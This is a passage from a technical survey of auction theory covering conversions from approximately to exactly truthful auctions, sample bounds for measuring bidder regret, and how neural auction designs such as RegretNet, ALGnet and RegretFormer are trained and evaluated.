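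Gonczarowski and Weinberg use this bound to compare the best η-BIC auction with the best BIC auction. For additive bidders with values in [0,H], the first earns at most

2n·√(mHη)

more than the second. Their learning theorem relies on this gap, but it never has to run the conversion, because the comparison only requires that a conversion exist.

With two bidders, two items and H = 1, the gap is at most 4√(2η). Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 requires an η of about 3 in a million. At η = 0.001, the bound is 0.18, or 9% of the two items' maximum combined value.

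The formula is slightly pessimistic for ordinary sales because it allows for outcomes that every bidder can enjoy at once, with a total value of up to nmH. If each item goes to at most one bidder, the total is at most mH, and the same calculation gives 2√(nmHη). A gap of 0.01 then requires an η of about 6 in a million.

### Running the conversion quickly

Step 3 is slow because each utility is an average over all combinations of the other bidders' possible valuations. With ten bidders and 100 possible valuations each, there are 100^9 combinations.

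Estimating the averages from samples breaks exact truthfulness, even when the errors are small. Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues (2020), in *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction*, give an example with one replica and one surrogate, which should be matched if the replica's average utility is positive. Suppose the utility is 1 with probability 2% and about −0.0102 otherwise, for an average of 0.01. An estimate from 50 samples is negative 36% of the time, and the seller then makes no match. If the utility were always 0.01, the seller would always make the match. A truthful rule has to treat these two cases alike because the average utility is the same.

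The solution is a Bernoulli factory, which uses flips of a coin with unknown bias p to produce an event with probability exactly f(p), without estimating p. *Bernoulli Factories and Black-Box Reductions in Mechanism Design* (2017) uses one to choose a random matching that favours pairs with high average values. The probabilities are exactly right even though the seller never learns the averages, so bidders still have no reason to lie.

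That method was designed for welfare, where no pair has a negative value. Utilities can be negative because prices are subtracted from them. Suppose a buyer's value is almost always 1 and very rarely 0, and the auction charges 1 to a buyer who reports 1. A method that matches every replica will usually match a buyer whose value is 0 to a surrogate who pays 1. The seller must compensate this buyer to keep the auction individually rational. But then buyers whose value is 1 can claim the same compensation by reporting 0, and revenue can fall almost to zero.

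Cai and colleagues replace each utility w with δ·ln(exp(w/δ) + 1), where δ is a small positive number. The result is always positive, close to w when w is well above zero, and close to zero when w is well below it. With δ = 0.1, 0.5 becomes 0.5007 and −0.5 becomes 0.0007. With this replacement, bad matches are rare enough that the compensation is small.

The resulting conversion needs only samples from the bidders' distributions, and its running time is polynomial in the total number of possible valuations. It applies when the outcomes are downward-closed, meaning that the seller can always exclude a bidder without changing what the others get. Auctions of items satisfy this condition, but deciding whether to build a bridge that everyone will use does not. For such cases, Cai and colleagues have a separate conversion that requires full knowledge of the distributions.

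### Keeping welfare unchanged

Replica–surrogate matching can reduce welfare, because some bidders get nothing and others get items meant for someone else. This matters to sellers such as a government selling radio spectrum, which may care about welfare as well as revenue. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) gives a conversion that never reduces welfare.

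The method represents each bidder's possible valuations as points in a network, with an arrow from one valuation to another if a bidder with the first would be at least as happy with the outcome and price assigned to the second. If the arrows form a loop and at least one of them represents a real gain, the seller gives each valuation the outcome and price of the next one in the loop, which leaves none of them worse off. If some valuations are more likely than others, the seller makes the swap only part of the time. When no such loops remain, the seller lowers the prices for valuations that still have regret, and for any others that would otherwise begin to envy them. With several bidders, the method works on each bidder's average outcomes, and Border's lemma shows that some feasible auction produces the new averages.

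The table compares the conversions for n bidders with K possible valuations each, leaving out constants. Values for an outcome lie in [0,1], and the last two columns use n = 2 and η = 0.0001.

| Conversion | Outcomes | What the seller needs | Revenue loss | K = 10 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, from samples | Downward-closed | Samples | n√η | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cai and colleagues, general | Any | Full distributions | nKη | 0.002 | 0.2 |
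| Conitzer and colleagues | Any | Exact average outcome for each valuation | nKη | 0.002 | 0.2 |

When only a few valuations have regret, targeted price cuts can lose much less revenue than a general discount. In one example from Conitzer and colleagues, one valuation out of 100 has regret, and replica–surrogate matching loses at least 12 times as much revenue as targeted cuts.

But requiring the same welfare can also sacrifice a lot of revenue. Conitzer and colleagues prove that a loss of order nKη is sometimes unavoidable, and a small variant of their example shows why. Suppose a buyer is equally likely to have any of 100 valuations, and call the buyer with the j-th valuation buyer j. Buyer j values option j at very slightly more than 0.001·j, option j − 1 at 0.001·j, and every other option at zero. The auction sells option j to buyer j for 0.001·j and earns 0.0505 on average. Every buyer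 except the first could gain almost 0.001 by pretending to be the previous buyer.

To preserve welfare, every buyer must keep their own option. Buyer 1 can pay only about 0.001, and each later buyer can pay barely more than the one before without preferring that buyer's option, so revenue falls to about 0.001. If the seller instead lets the buyers choose again at the old prices, nearly all of them move down one option, but the seller still earns 0.0495 and the loss of welfare is negligible.

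### When only expected regret is small

If all valuations are equally likely, Conitzer and colleagues' bound also holds when η is the expected regret instead of the largest regret. They prove that without this assumption, no welfare-preserving conversion can guarantee a small revenue loss, even with one buyer.

For example, suppose a company offers a basic subscription for free, and standard and premium subscriptions for $1 each. Almost all buyers value premium at $1.01, standard at $1 and basic at nothing. One buyer in a thousand values standard at $1.01 and basic at $1, and one in a thousand values only basic, at $0.01. The auction gives each buyer the subscription they value most. A buyer assigned to standard would gain $0.99 by switching to basic, but such buyers are so rare that expected regret is about $0.001.

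To make this truthful without changing who gets what, the company can charge at most one cent for basic, two cents for standard and three cents for premium. Revenue falls from almost $1 to at most three cents. If the company instead lets the rare buyers switch to basic, it keeps nearly all of its revenue, and welfare falls only slightly. The impossibility result therefore doesn't contradict the discount formula, which also requires only small expected regret but lets buyers switch.

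### Many items

All of these running times depend on the number of possible valuations, which is ten billion per bidder when there are ten items with ten possible values each.

Replica–surrogate matching needs at least that many samples because most replicas must have a surrogate with nearly the same valuation. With K possible valuations and ℓ surrogates, the proof allows a fraction of order √(K/ℓ) of the replicas to lack such a surrogate. Ignoring constants, reducing that fraction to 1% with ten items would take 10^14 draws for each bidder. The seller can't generate these draws from an estimated distribution, because the real bidder has to be indistinguishable from the replicas, and any error in the estimate would leave some incentive to lie.

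Gonczarowski and Weinberg therefore can't use the conversion to make their learned auction exactly BIC without losing the polynomial sample bound. They ask whether a polynomial number of samples could be enough, with only a small revenue loss, when item values are independent. Daskalakis and Weinberg had shown that it is enough when each bidder's values for all the items come from the same distribution, because the symmetry greatly reduces the number of cases. Gonczarowski and Weinberg knew of no other family of distributions for which even a subexponential number is enough.

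The general problem still appears to be open in late 2026. Cai and colleagues cite a discouraging result by Gergatsouli and co-authors on the related problem of turning a welfare-maximizing algorithm into a truthful auction. Any general method that can only query the algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even for one additive buyer with independent values. It is unknown whether methods that use samples face a similar limit.

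### Converting to dominant-strategy truthfulness

The conversions for several bidders produce BIC auctions, because they work with averages over the other bidders' valuations. Making the auction DSIC can reduce revenue by an amount that doesn't shrink with η. Yao (2016), in *On Solutions for the Maximum Revenue Multi-item Auction*, considers two additive bidders and two items, with each value independently 1 or 2 with equal probability. The best BIC auction earns exactly 2% more than the best DSIC one. A seller who starts with the best BIC auction therefore has to give up that difference to make it DSIC, even though its η is already zero.

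This doesn't rule out a conversion from η-DSIC to DSIC that loses little revenue. Gonczarowski and Weinberg pose it as an open problem, and Conitzer and colleagues also leave conversion to DSIC open. *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (2026) explains one difficulty. Working with each bidder's average allocation can compress a BIC problem to polynomial size, but DSIC constraints apply separately at every profile of rivals' reports, and the bidders must still share the same supply.

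Exact truthfulness is easier to achieve in some special cases. *Auction Design with ROI-Constrained Bidders* (2026) studies the sale of one item to bidders who require a minimum return on what they spend. Its version of Myerson's auction fails to be exactly truthful (DSIC) only at profiles that occur with probability zero. Raising the winning threshold by any positive amount σ, and charging the winner the higher threshold, makes the auction exactly truthful. The revenue loss shrinks to zero as σ does.

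An auction may also be DSIC only for a finite list of valuations, for example when a designer solves the problem on a grid. *Limitations of Incentive Compatibility on Discrete Type Spaces* (2020) shows that extending truthfulness to all the valuations in between costs no revenue if the set of feasible outcomes is downward-closed. For some other outcome sets, the best auction that is truthful for the listed valuations can earn arbitrarily many times as much as the best auction that is also truthful for those in between.

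## How many samples does it take to measure regret and keep it low on new bidders?

With several bidders and many items, the conversions to exact truthfulness take too many samples to be practical. A seller who keeps a low-regret auction instead must know that its regret will stay low for new bidders. About 10,000 fresh valuation profiles are enough to check this for a finished auction, but the proven bounds require vastly more if the seller used the same profiles to design it.

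### Testing a finished auction

Suppose no bidder values the full bundle at more than 1, and the auction is individually rational and never pays bidders. A bidder's regret at any profile then lies between 0 and 1. The seller draws N fresh profiles, computes the regret at each one and takes the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average is within ε of the expected regret with probability at least 1 − δ if

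N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.001 and 95% confidence, that is about 1.8 million profiles.

Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic here because it allows for the largest possible fluctuations, as when regret is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The variance is then 1/4. But a quantity between 0 and 1 with a mean of r has a variance of at most r(1 − r), so an expected regret of 0.001 implies a variance below 0.001. Bernstein's inequality makes use of the variance σ²:

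N ≥ 2 · (σ² + ε/3) · ln(2/δ) / ε².

With σ² = 0.001, this comes to about 9,800 profiles. The variance is highest when regret is 1 in one profile out of 1,000 and 0 in the rest. A sample of 10,000 profiles would then contain about ten such profiles, give or take three, so the average would rarely be off by as much as 0.001.

The seller doesn't know in advance that the true regret is near 0.001, but a low average in the sample is good evidence that the true regret is low. If it were 0.002 or more, the chance of seeing an average of 0.001 or less on 10,000 profiles would be under 5%, by Chernoff's inequality. Dütting and colleagues tested their trained auctions on that many profiles. If each of m items can be worth up to 1, the number of profiles required by Bernstein's inequality is m times as large, or about 20,000 for two items.

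Estimating revenue to the same precision takes more data, because revenue varies much more. A posted price of 1/2 earns either 1/2 or nothing from a buyer whose value is uniform on [0,1]. The variance is 1/16, and Bernstein's inequality guarantees that precision with about 460,000 samples.

The seller can also use one test set to compare several finished auctions. With 100 candidates, the union bound replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(200/δ), which raises the number of profiles needed from about 10,000 to 22,000.

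### When the same samples chose the auction

Regret on the samples can understate regret on new bidders if the seller used those samples to choose the auction. In the earlier one-buyer auction, anyone who reports at least 1/2 wins and pays their full report. If the seller adds an exception so that a winner whose report exactly matches a sampled value pays only 1/2, no sampled buyer can gain by lying, and regret on the samples is zero. But a new buyer with a value v above 1/2 could save v − 1/2 by reporting 1/2, and expected regret is 1/8.

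As with revenue, we can fix a class of auctions in advance and show that sample regret is accurate for all of them at once. Dütting and colleagues measure how rich the class is by its covering number. To find the distance between two auctions, they add up the differences in all allocation probabilities and payments at each profile, then take the largest total over all profiles. The covering number C(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class. It plays the same role as the number of auctions in a finite class.

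Their theorem covers individually rational auctions for bidders who value no bundle at more than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every auction in the class satisfies

average true regret ≤ average sample regret + 2Δ + c·√(ln(1/δ)/N),

where both averages are over the n bidders, c is a constant, and Δ is the smallest value, over all ε > 0, of

ε/n + 2·√(2·ln C(ε/2)/N).

The matching bound for revenue is

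true revenue ≥ sample revenue − 2nΔ − c′·n·√(ln(1/δ)/N),

where c′ is another constant. The errors are n times as large because revenue is a total over the bidders.

The maximum over misreports is the difficult part of the proof, because there are infinitely many possible lies and the best one changes with the auction and the profile. Dütting and colleagues show that this doesn't make the class meaningfully richer. Suppose two auctions always give a bidder utilities within 0.01 of each other, whatever the bidder's valuation and report. If the best lie in the first auction yields 0.30, the same lie yields at least 0.29 in the second, and so does the best lie there. The same argument works in reverse, so the two maximums are within 0.01 of each other. The utilities from telling the truth are also within 0.01, so the regrets differ by at most 0.02.

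A set of auctions that approximates every utility in the class to within ε/2 therefore approximates every regret to within ε. This is why the bound uses the covering number at radius ε/2 and doesn't depend on the number of possible lies.

### The bound for neural networks

Dütting and colleagues apply the theorem to RegretNet, which uses one neural network to choose the allocation and another to set the payments. Let h be the number of hidden layers in each network, d the total number of parameters, and W a limit on the sum of their absolute values. Let M be the number of units in a layer or the product mn, whichever is larger. For additive or unit-demand bidders, Δ is at most of order

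√(h·d·ln(N·W·M)/N).

The bound comes from rounding every parameter to a grid and counting the resulting networks. With d parameters, the count is the number of grid values per parameter raised to the power d. A rounding error can grow by a factor of up to 2W in each layer, so deeper networks need an exponentially finer grid. Taking the logarithm of the count turns these two exponents into the factors d and h.

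For bidders with arbitrary values for bundles, M includes n·2^m instead of mn. The logarithm reduces 2^m to a factor of about m, but the number of parameters d still grows exponentially with the number of items because the allocation network has a separate output for every bundle.

For two additive bidders and two items, the experiments used two hidden layers of 100 units in each network, or about 22,000 parameters in total. The training set had 640,000 profiles. Let W be 2,000, which is roughly what the absolute values of the random starting weights add up to, and set the hidden constant to 1. Then

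Δ ≈ √(2 × 22,000 × 25.6 / 640,000) ≈ 1.33,

and the theorem allows true regret to exceed sample regret by more than 2.6. Regret can't exceed 1 under the theorem's assumptions, so the bound rules nothing out. On the test profiles, Dütting and colleagues reported regret below 0.001.

The value of W makes little difference, since even W = 1 gives a Δ of 1.1. The chosen constant is generous, because the explicit covering numbers in the proof give a Δ above 3. The simplified formula requires about 7 trillion profiles to reduce 2Δ to 0.001.

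Part of the excess comes from ignoring that regret has low variance when it is low. If the seller instead repeated the Chernoff calculation for every auction in the cover, about 3 billion profiles would suffice to show that a sample regret of 0.001 means a true regret of at most about 0.002. This is still nearly 5,000 times as many as the experiments used.

Qin, He and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of Permutation-Equivariance in Auction Mechanisms*, measured the gap between training and test regret. They trained RegretNet on 640,000 profiles for one item and two, three or five bidders, then tested it on 5,000 new ones. Training and test regret differed by 0.00006 to 0.00011. These gaps are far smaller than the bound, but they are between a third and two thirds of the test regret, which was below 0.0002. Some of the gap may come not from overfitting but from a much more thorough search for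 profitable lies in testing, which used 1,000 random starting points instead of one.

The theorem explains why sample regret eventually becomes reliable. For a network of fixed size, the error shrinks at a rate of about 1/√N, however many lies are possible. But the theorem doesn't explain why 640,000 profiles were enough, or why RegretNet also worked well in small settings with only about 5,000, because the bound covers every network of the given size, including any that memorize the training profiles. Training presumably doesn't find such networks, but the proof doesn't show this.

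In a 2021 summary for *Communications of the ACM*, Dütting and colleagues say the bounds give confidence intervals for revenue and for violations of truthfulness. At the network sizes they used, these intervals are wider than the range of possible values. So a seller's evidence about new bidders comes from the regret on fresh test profiles, which doesn't depend on network size.

### Using symmetry

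A seller can sometimes shrink the class of auctions without losing revenue. Suppose the bidders are interchangeable, meaning that swapping their valuations leaves the distribution of profiles unchanged. The seller can then take any auction, run it under every relabelling of the bidders, and average the outcomes. The same averaging works for interchangeable items.

Qin and colleagues prove that averaging leaves expected revenue unchanged and never raises total expected regret. Regret doesn't rise because a bidder in the averaged auction must choose one lie for all the relabellings, rather than the best lie for each. In their experiment with five bidders and one item, averaging a trained network reduced its regret from 0.00016 to 0.00007, while revenue stayed at 0.658.

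Averaging also never moves two auctions further apart, so the averaged class has a covering number no larger than the original one. Qin and colleagues conclude that symmetry reduces the number of samples needed, but their theorem shows only that the covering number doesn't increase, and it guarantees no minimum saving. Exact averaging is also impractical in large auctions, since five bidders and ten items have about 435 million relabellings.

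### Estimating regret when bidders can't see the other bids

In *Estimating Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, Balcan and colleagues estimate the largest interim regret over all the valuations a bidder might have. They study existing auction formats that aren't truthful, such as first-price auctions. They suggest that an ad exchange, for example, could use the estimate to see how much switching to first-price auctions would weaken the incentive to bid truthfully.

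For each combination of a bidder's true valuation and a lie, the seller averages the gain from lying over the sampled profiles of the other bidders, assuming their values are independent of this bidder's. The estimate is the largest of these averages. For expected regret, the seller instead finds the best lie at each profile and then averages the gains.

This order makes the statistics harder, even for a single auction fixed in advance. There are infinitely many combinations of valuation and lie, and one may have the largest average on the samples by chance. The seller therefore needs uniform convergence over all of them. For a first-price auction of one item, the class of utility functions has a pseudo-dimension of 2, however many bidders there are. With two bidders, the true maximum then exceeds the sample maximum by at most about 0.15 for 10,000 samples and 0.02 for a million, at 95% confidence.

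A computer can't check infinitely many combinations, so Balcan and colleagues restrict both the valuation and the lie to a finite set. The simplest choice is an evenly spaced grid. This is risky because utility can jump between grid points when a slightly higher bid turns a loss into a win.

For example, a bidder with a value of 1 faces one rival in a first-price auction and tries the reports 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

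- If the rival's sampled values are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the best report is just above 0.4 or just above 0.6. Either gains almost 0.3 on average. On the grid, the best report is 0.5, which gains 0.25.
- If the four sampled values all lie between 0.775 and 0.85, a report just above 0.85 always wins and gains almost 0.15. On the grid, a report of 0.75 always loses, and a report of 1 wins but leaves no profit. The estimated gain is zero.

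The grid fails in the second case because all the jumps fall between the same two grid points. Balcan and colleagues therefore require the jumps to be dispersed. For a single value, this means that within a distance w of any report, the bidder's utility jumps in at most k of the N samples. Moving a report by at most w to the nearest grid point then has little effect on the average utility. In the samples without a jump, utility changes by at most w times the steepest slope, L. In the other k, it changes by at most 2, because utilities lie between −1 and 1. Allowing for the rounding of both the valuation and the lie, the grid underestimates the largest average gain by at most

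4Lw + 8k/N.

Dispersion holds with high probability if the density of each bidder's value never exceeds κ. A short interval then contains few of the rivals' values, and a grid spacing of about 1/(κ√N) makes k at most about n√N, up to logarithmic factors. This bound on the density excludes values that bunch at round numbers.

A jump occurs where a change in the report changes who gets what. The allocation depends only on the reports, so the jumps are in the same places whatever the bidder's true valuation is, and the seller doesn't have to check them separately for every possible valuation. If the report stays fixed and the true valuation varies, there are no jumps.

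The table gives the resulting error bounds without constants or logarithmic factors. The last column shows the number of samples needed for an error of 0.1 when n = 5, m = 2 and κ = 1.

| Auction | Error × √N | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| First-price, one item | 1/κ + n | 3,600 |
| Second-price with spiteful bidders | 1/κ + n | 3,600 |
| Generalized second-price | 1/κ + n^(3/2) | 15,000 |
| Discriminatory or uniform-price, m identical units | 1/κ + n·m² | 44,000 |
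| First-price with bids on bundles of m items | 1/κ + (n+1)^(2m)·√m | 340 million |

Spiteful bidders lose utility when their rivals gain, so a second-price auction is no longer truthful for them. Search engines sell advertising slots through the generalized second-price auction, which ranks advertisers by their weighted bids and charges each, per click, the lowest bid that would have kept their slot. The bound covers many choices of weights at once, so a seller can use the same samples to compare how different weights affect truthfulness. In a discriminatory auction, winners pay what they bid for each unit, and in a uniform-price auction they all pay the same market-clearing price.

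Most of the 340 million samples in the last row are needed because the method uses a grid. The pseudo-dimension in that case is of order m·2^m·log n, or about 13, which alone would require only about a thousand samples, ignoring constants. Balcan and colleagues also give a greedy method that avoids the dispersion requirement. It adds a new combination of valuation and lie only if its gains on the samples differ enough from those of every combination already chosen. The method works for any auction, but it may be computationally very hard to find the next combination or show that none is left.

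### The best lie still has to be found

The test of a finished auction and the main RegretNet theorem both assume that the seller knows the exact regret at every sampled profile. To compute it, the seller has to find the bidder's best misreport.

Searching a grid avoids this assumption, but it is practical only when a valuation consists of very few numbers. With a million samples and κ = 1, the grid spacing is about 0.001. A bidder with one value then has about a thousand possible valuations, and the seller has to check about a million pairs of true and reported valuations. If bidders can bid on each of two items and on the pair, a valuation has three numbers, so there are about a billion valuations and 10^18 pairs to check.

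Dütting and colleagues also prove a version of their theorem in which the seller tries Q random lies at each profile and keeps the one that gains the bidder the most. This version assumes that allocations and payments never change too quickly as reports change, so that a lie close to the best one gains almost as much. It adds an error term that, for additive bidders, shrinks only as Q^(−1/m), where m is the number of items. Halving that term takes four times as many lies with two items and 1,024 times as many with ten.

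They tried this with 100 random lies per profile. With two items and values in [0,1], the nearest random lie is typically within about 0.05 of the best lie in both values. The results were similar to those from their main method. With ten items, the nearest is typically off by 0.3 or more in at least one value, and the trained auctions had higher regret because 100 lies were too few.

For their main results, they searched by gradient ascent, which adjusts a lie step by step to raise the bidder's utility. At each test profile, they ran 2,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points and kept the most profitable lie. This is feasible with ten items, but the search can stop before finding the best lie. The gain it finds is therefore only a lower bound on the bidder's regret, and testing more profiles doesn't tighten this bound.

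## How are low-regret auctions trained, and what revenue do they report?

Most low-regret auctions are variations on RegretNet, which Dütting and colleagues built from an allocation network and a payment network. Training adjusts both networks to raise revenue on sampled valuation profiles while keeping regret low. In experiments with up to five bidders and ten items, these auctions appear to earn more than the truthful auctions used for comparison. With one bidder, they appear to earn more than any truthful auction can.

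### From bids to allocations and payments

Both networks receive every bidder's bid for every item. The allocation network turns these bids into a score for each bidder and item, plus a score for leaving the item unsold. A softmax function converts the scores for each item into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. For example, scores of 2 for bidder 1, 1 for bidder 2 and 0 for no sale become probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities for each item always add up to 100%, so the auction never sells an item twice.

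Unit-demand bidders want at most one item, so each bidder's allocation probabilities must also add up to at most 1. The network computes two sets of scores, applies a softmax across bidders to one and across items to the other, and uses the smaller probability for each bidder-item pair. The seller can always carry out the result as a lottery over assignments that give each bidder at most one item.

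The payment network sets a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, who pays that fraction of the reported value of their allocation. Suppose a bidder bids 0.8 and 0.3 for two items and gets them with probabilities 0.67 and 0.2. The allocation is worth about 0.6 on average according to these bids. If the network sets the fraction at 0.7, the bidder pays about 0.42. A truthful bidder never pays more than the allocation is worth to them, so the auction is individually rational whatever the networks' weights are.

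The network's design does not guarantee truthfulness. If the payment were a fixed fraction of the bid, a bidder could pay less by bidding less, so the fraction has to fall as the bid rises. For example, to imitate a second-price auction when the rival bids 0.4, the payment network must charge 50% of a bid of 0.8 but 80% of a bid of 0.5.

### The training loop

Training looks for weights that minimize

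−revenue + Σ λ_i·r_i + (ρ/2)·Σ r_i²,

where r_i is bidder i's average regret on the samples. The multiplier λ_i sets the price of regret for bidder i, and the quadratic term penalizes large regrets more heavily. Two loops run inside each other:

1. Take a batch of 128 profiles. For each bidder in each profile, start from some misreport and improve it with 25 steps of gradient ascent.
2. Treat the resulting misreports as the best lies, calculate regret from them, and change the weights of both networks by one small step that lowers the loss (gradient descent).
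3. After every 100 batches, raise each λ_i by ρ times bidder i's current regret.

The program saves the misreports and resumes from them the next time it reaches the same profiles. ρ starts at 1 and increases every two passes through the data. With 640,000 training profiles and up to 80 passes, the program updates the weights up to 400,000 times, and it adjusts the misreports 25 times before each update.

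The earlier one-buyer auction, where a winner who bids b pays 1/2 + a(b − 1/2), shows why the multiplier has to rise. Its revenue is 1/4 + r, where the expected regret r can be anything up to 1/8. With ρ = 1, the loss is

−1/4 − (1 − λ)·r + r²/2.

When λ = 0, the loss is lowest at the maximum regret of 1/8. Each update then adds 1/8 to λ. After eight updates λ is 1, and the loss is lowest at zero regret.

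RegretNet's regret doesn't reach zero in practice. One reason is that when a seller can use lotteries, the revenue gained per unit of regret grows as regret approaches zero, so at any finite penalty weight λ, a little regret raises revenue by more than it raises the penalty. Gradient methods also can't guarantee that they have found the best network weights or the bidders' most profitable misreports.

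### What RegretNet reported

Dütting and colleagues tested the trained auctions on 10,000 new profiles, with additive bidders and all values uniform on [0,1]. The table shows average regret per bidder.

| Bidders | Items | RegretNet's revenue | Regret | Truthful auction for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.554 | under 0.001 | 0.550 (the optimum) |
| 2 | 2 | about 0.88 | under 0.001 | 0.862 (best found earlier) |
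| 3 | 10 | 5.541 | under 0.002 | 5.310 (items sold separately) |
| 5 | 10 | 6.778 | under 0.005 | 6.716 (items sold separately) |

In the last two rows, the baseline is a separate Myerson auction for each item. This format becomes optimal as the number of bidders grows, which helps explain why RegretNet's lead shrinks from 4% with three bidders to 1% with five.

These leads are small compared with the revenue that might be lost by removing the regret. With three bidders and a regret of 0.002 each, the square-root formula for converting an auction to exact (Bayesian) truthfulness guarantees revenue of about 5.18, less than the 5.310 from selling the items separately.

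For an auction with two bidders and three items, RegretNet took about 9 hours to train, while the linear program took 69 hours to solve. The linear program's revenue was higher, 1.53 against 1.291, but only because it overcharged some bidders, and its regret was at least 19 times as high. Dütting and colleagues couldn't solve the program for a finer grid within a week, while RegretNet took less than 13 hours even with five bidders and ten items.

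### How revenue can exceed the optimum by more than the regret

With one buyer and two items, RegretNet earned 0.004 more than the optimum, with a regret below 0.001. Ivanov, Safiulin and colleagues (2022) retrained the network in *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* and found a larger excess over the optimum, with revenue of 0.572 and regret of 0.0007. That excess is more than 30 times the regret.

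The extra revenue can come from lotteries with small surcharges, like those of Balseiro and colleagues. Suppose one buyer's value for a single item is uniform on [0,1], so the best truthful auction earns 0.25. The seller sets ten evenly spaced thresholds from 0.455 to 0.545. For each threshold the buyer's report reaches, the buyer gets another 10% chance of winning and pays 10% of that threshold. This auction is truthful and earns 0.2492, nearly the optimum. The seller then adds a surcharge of 0.001 at every threshold except the first.

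A buyer with a value of 0.9 pays all nine surcharges, because avoiding even one would mean giving up a 10% chance of winning, which is worth 0.0355 to them after the price of that step. Only buyers with values between 0.465 and 0.555 can gain by lying, and they gain at most 0.001 by dropping down one step. The results are

- expected revenue from truthful reports ≈ 0.2536,
- expected regret = 0.000045.

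The excess revenue is about 80 times the regret, because nearly half of buyers pay every surcharge while only 9% can gain by avoiding one. But if those 9% lie, the seller loses the price of a whole step from each of them, and revenue falls to 0.249, slightly less than a posted price of 1/2 would earn.

In the optimal auction for one buyer and two items with uniformly distributed values, the buyer's chance of getting an item jumps from 0 to 1 at certain values, but in RegretNet's trained networks it rises smoothly across the same boundaries. The gradual rise may be partly because softmax probabilities change gradually with the bids, but it also lets the seller collect extra revenue with very little regret.

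Revenue above the optimum isn't necessarily an error, but a network's revenue figure means little without its regret.

### ALGnet: a game between two networks

RegretNet's results depend heavily on how the penalties change during training. In *Auction learning as a two-player game*, Rahme, Jelassi and Weinberg (2020) trained RegretNet for one buyer and two items with three penalty schedules that Dütting and colleagues had used for auctions of different sizes. The schedule meant for this auction gave revenue of 0.552 and regret of 0.0001. The schedule for three bidders and ten items gave revenue of 0.573 and regret of 0.0012, and the one for five bidders and ten items gave revenue of 0.332 and regret of 0.0179. In the auction with five bidders and ten items, using the one-buyer schedule cut revenue by about 30%.

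Rahme and colleagues replaced the schedule with a fixed loss,

−(√P − √R) + R,

where P is total revenue and R is total expected regret. The part in brackets comes from the square-root relation for one buyer, so it ranks auctions by what they are guaranteed to earn once made truthful. An auction with revenue 1.01 and regret 0.02 scores 0.864, for example, and one with revenue 1.00 and regret 0.01 scores 0.9, so the second is better. The final R, which puts slightly more weight on low regret, made training faster. For several bidders, nobody had proved a similar relation for dominant-strategy truthfulness, but the loss still worked well in experiments.

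Their method, ALGnet, also trains a third network, the misreporter, to predict the best lie for any valuation profile. RegretNet searches for each lie separately, even when two profiles are almost identical. The misreporter's training raises the bidders' gains from lying, while the auction's training raises revenue and lowers those gains. Rahme and colleagues report that ALGnet is more efficient than RegretNet and produces auctions that are as good or better. A poorly trained misreporter may miss profitable lies, which would make the auction look more truthful than it is.

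### RegretFormer: attention and a regret budget

Ivanov and colleagues changed both the network and the way training limits regret. Their network, RegretFormer, uses attention layers, which update the information about each bid by comparing it with other bids for the same item and other bids by the same bidder. Reordering the bidders or items only reorders the outcome, and one network can handle auctions of different sizes. (RegretNet has to learn such symmetries from data, and its number of inputs is fixed.)

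The designer also chooses a regret budget, the total regret allowed as a share of revenue. A single multiplier rises when regret exceeds the budget and falls when regret is below it. Training starts with a looser budget, because a strict one might trap the network in an auction with little regret but also little revenue.

The table shows the reported revenue for budgets of 0.1% and 0.01%. The second column gives the revenue from the better of two truthful options, selling the items separately or as one bundle through Myerson's auction.

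| Bidders × items | Simple truthful auction | RegretNet, 0.1% | RegretFormer, 0.1% | RegretNet, 0.01% | RegretFormer, 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2 | 0.544 | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.551 | 0.556 |
| 2 × 2 | 0.839 | 0.889 | 0.908 | 0.825 | 0.861 |
| 2 × 3 | 1.278 | 1.317 | 1.416 | 1.249 | 1.327 |
| 2 × 5 | 2.188 | 2.339 | 2.453 | 2.121 | 2.339 |
| 3 × 10 | 5.312 | 5.590 | 6.121 | 5.020 | 5.745 |

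RegretFormer earned more than RegretNet in all four settings with several bidders, though it takes longer to train and needs more parameters. Under the tighter budget, RegretNet earned less than the simple truthful auction in all four. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that a seller who can't tolerate untruthfulness might do better with a classic auction.

The budgets apply to estimated regret, which is too low if the search misses the most profitable lies. With three bidders, ten items and the 0.01% budget, RegretNet appeared to meet its budget during training, when the search took 50 steps. A 1,000-step search after training found regret 3.7 times the budget.

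### Context, and faster training

CITransNet (Duan and colleagues, 2022) also combines RegretNet with attention. According to Ivanov and colleagues, it focuses on using contextual information about the bidders and items. In an ad auction, this might include who the advertiser is and who will see the ad. If values depend on such information, a seller can train one network on many kinds of sales instead of a separate one for each. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) write that newer attention-based networks, such as JTransNet for joint auctions, often have higher reported revenue than older ones but are more complex to train.

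More recently, Okada (2025), in *Accelerating Automated Auction Design using Sufficiency of Local Incentive Compatibility*, made training faster by replacing the 25-step search for profitable lies with a single step that starts from the truth. This relies on Carroll's theorem that, for additive bidders whose possible valuations form a convex set, an auction that rules out all profitable small lies, in both directions, also rules out large ones. Training time fell by about 80%. With two bidders and two items, revenue fell from 0.887 to 0.882, and regret rose from 0.0004 to 0.0007. With three bidders and ten items, revenue rose slightly, but regret nearly tripled, from 0.0022 to 0.0061.

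The theorem covers auctions where small lies gain a buyer exactly nothing. If small lies gain even a little, those gains can add up to a larger gain from a bigger lie. In the one-buyer auction with a = 0.08, a buyer with a value of 1 saves 0.0008 by reporting 0.99 and 0.04 by reporting 0.5.

These regret figures are all estimates, and later researchers re-measured them with stronger searches. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret Towards Reliable Regret Estimation* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) examines RegretNet, ALGnet, RegretFormer and CITransNet.

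### Training with few samples or real bids

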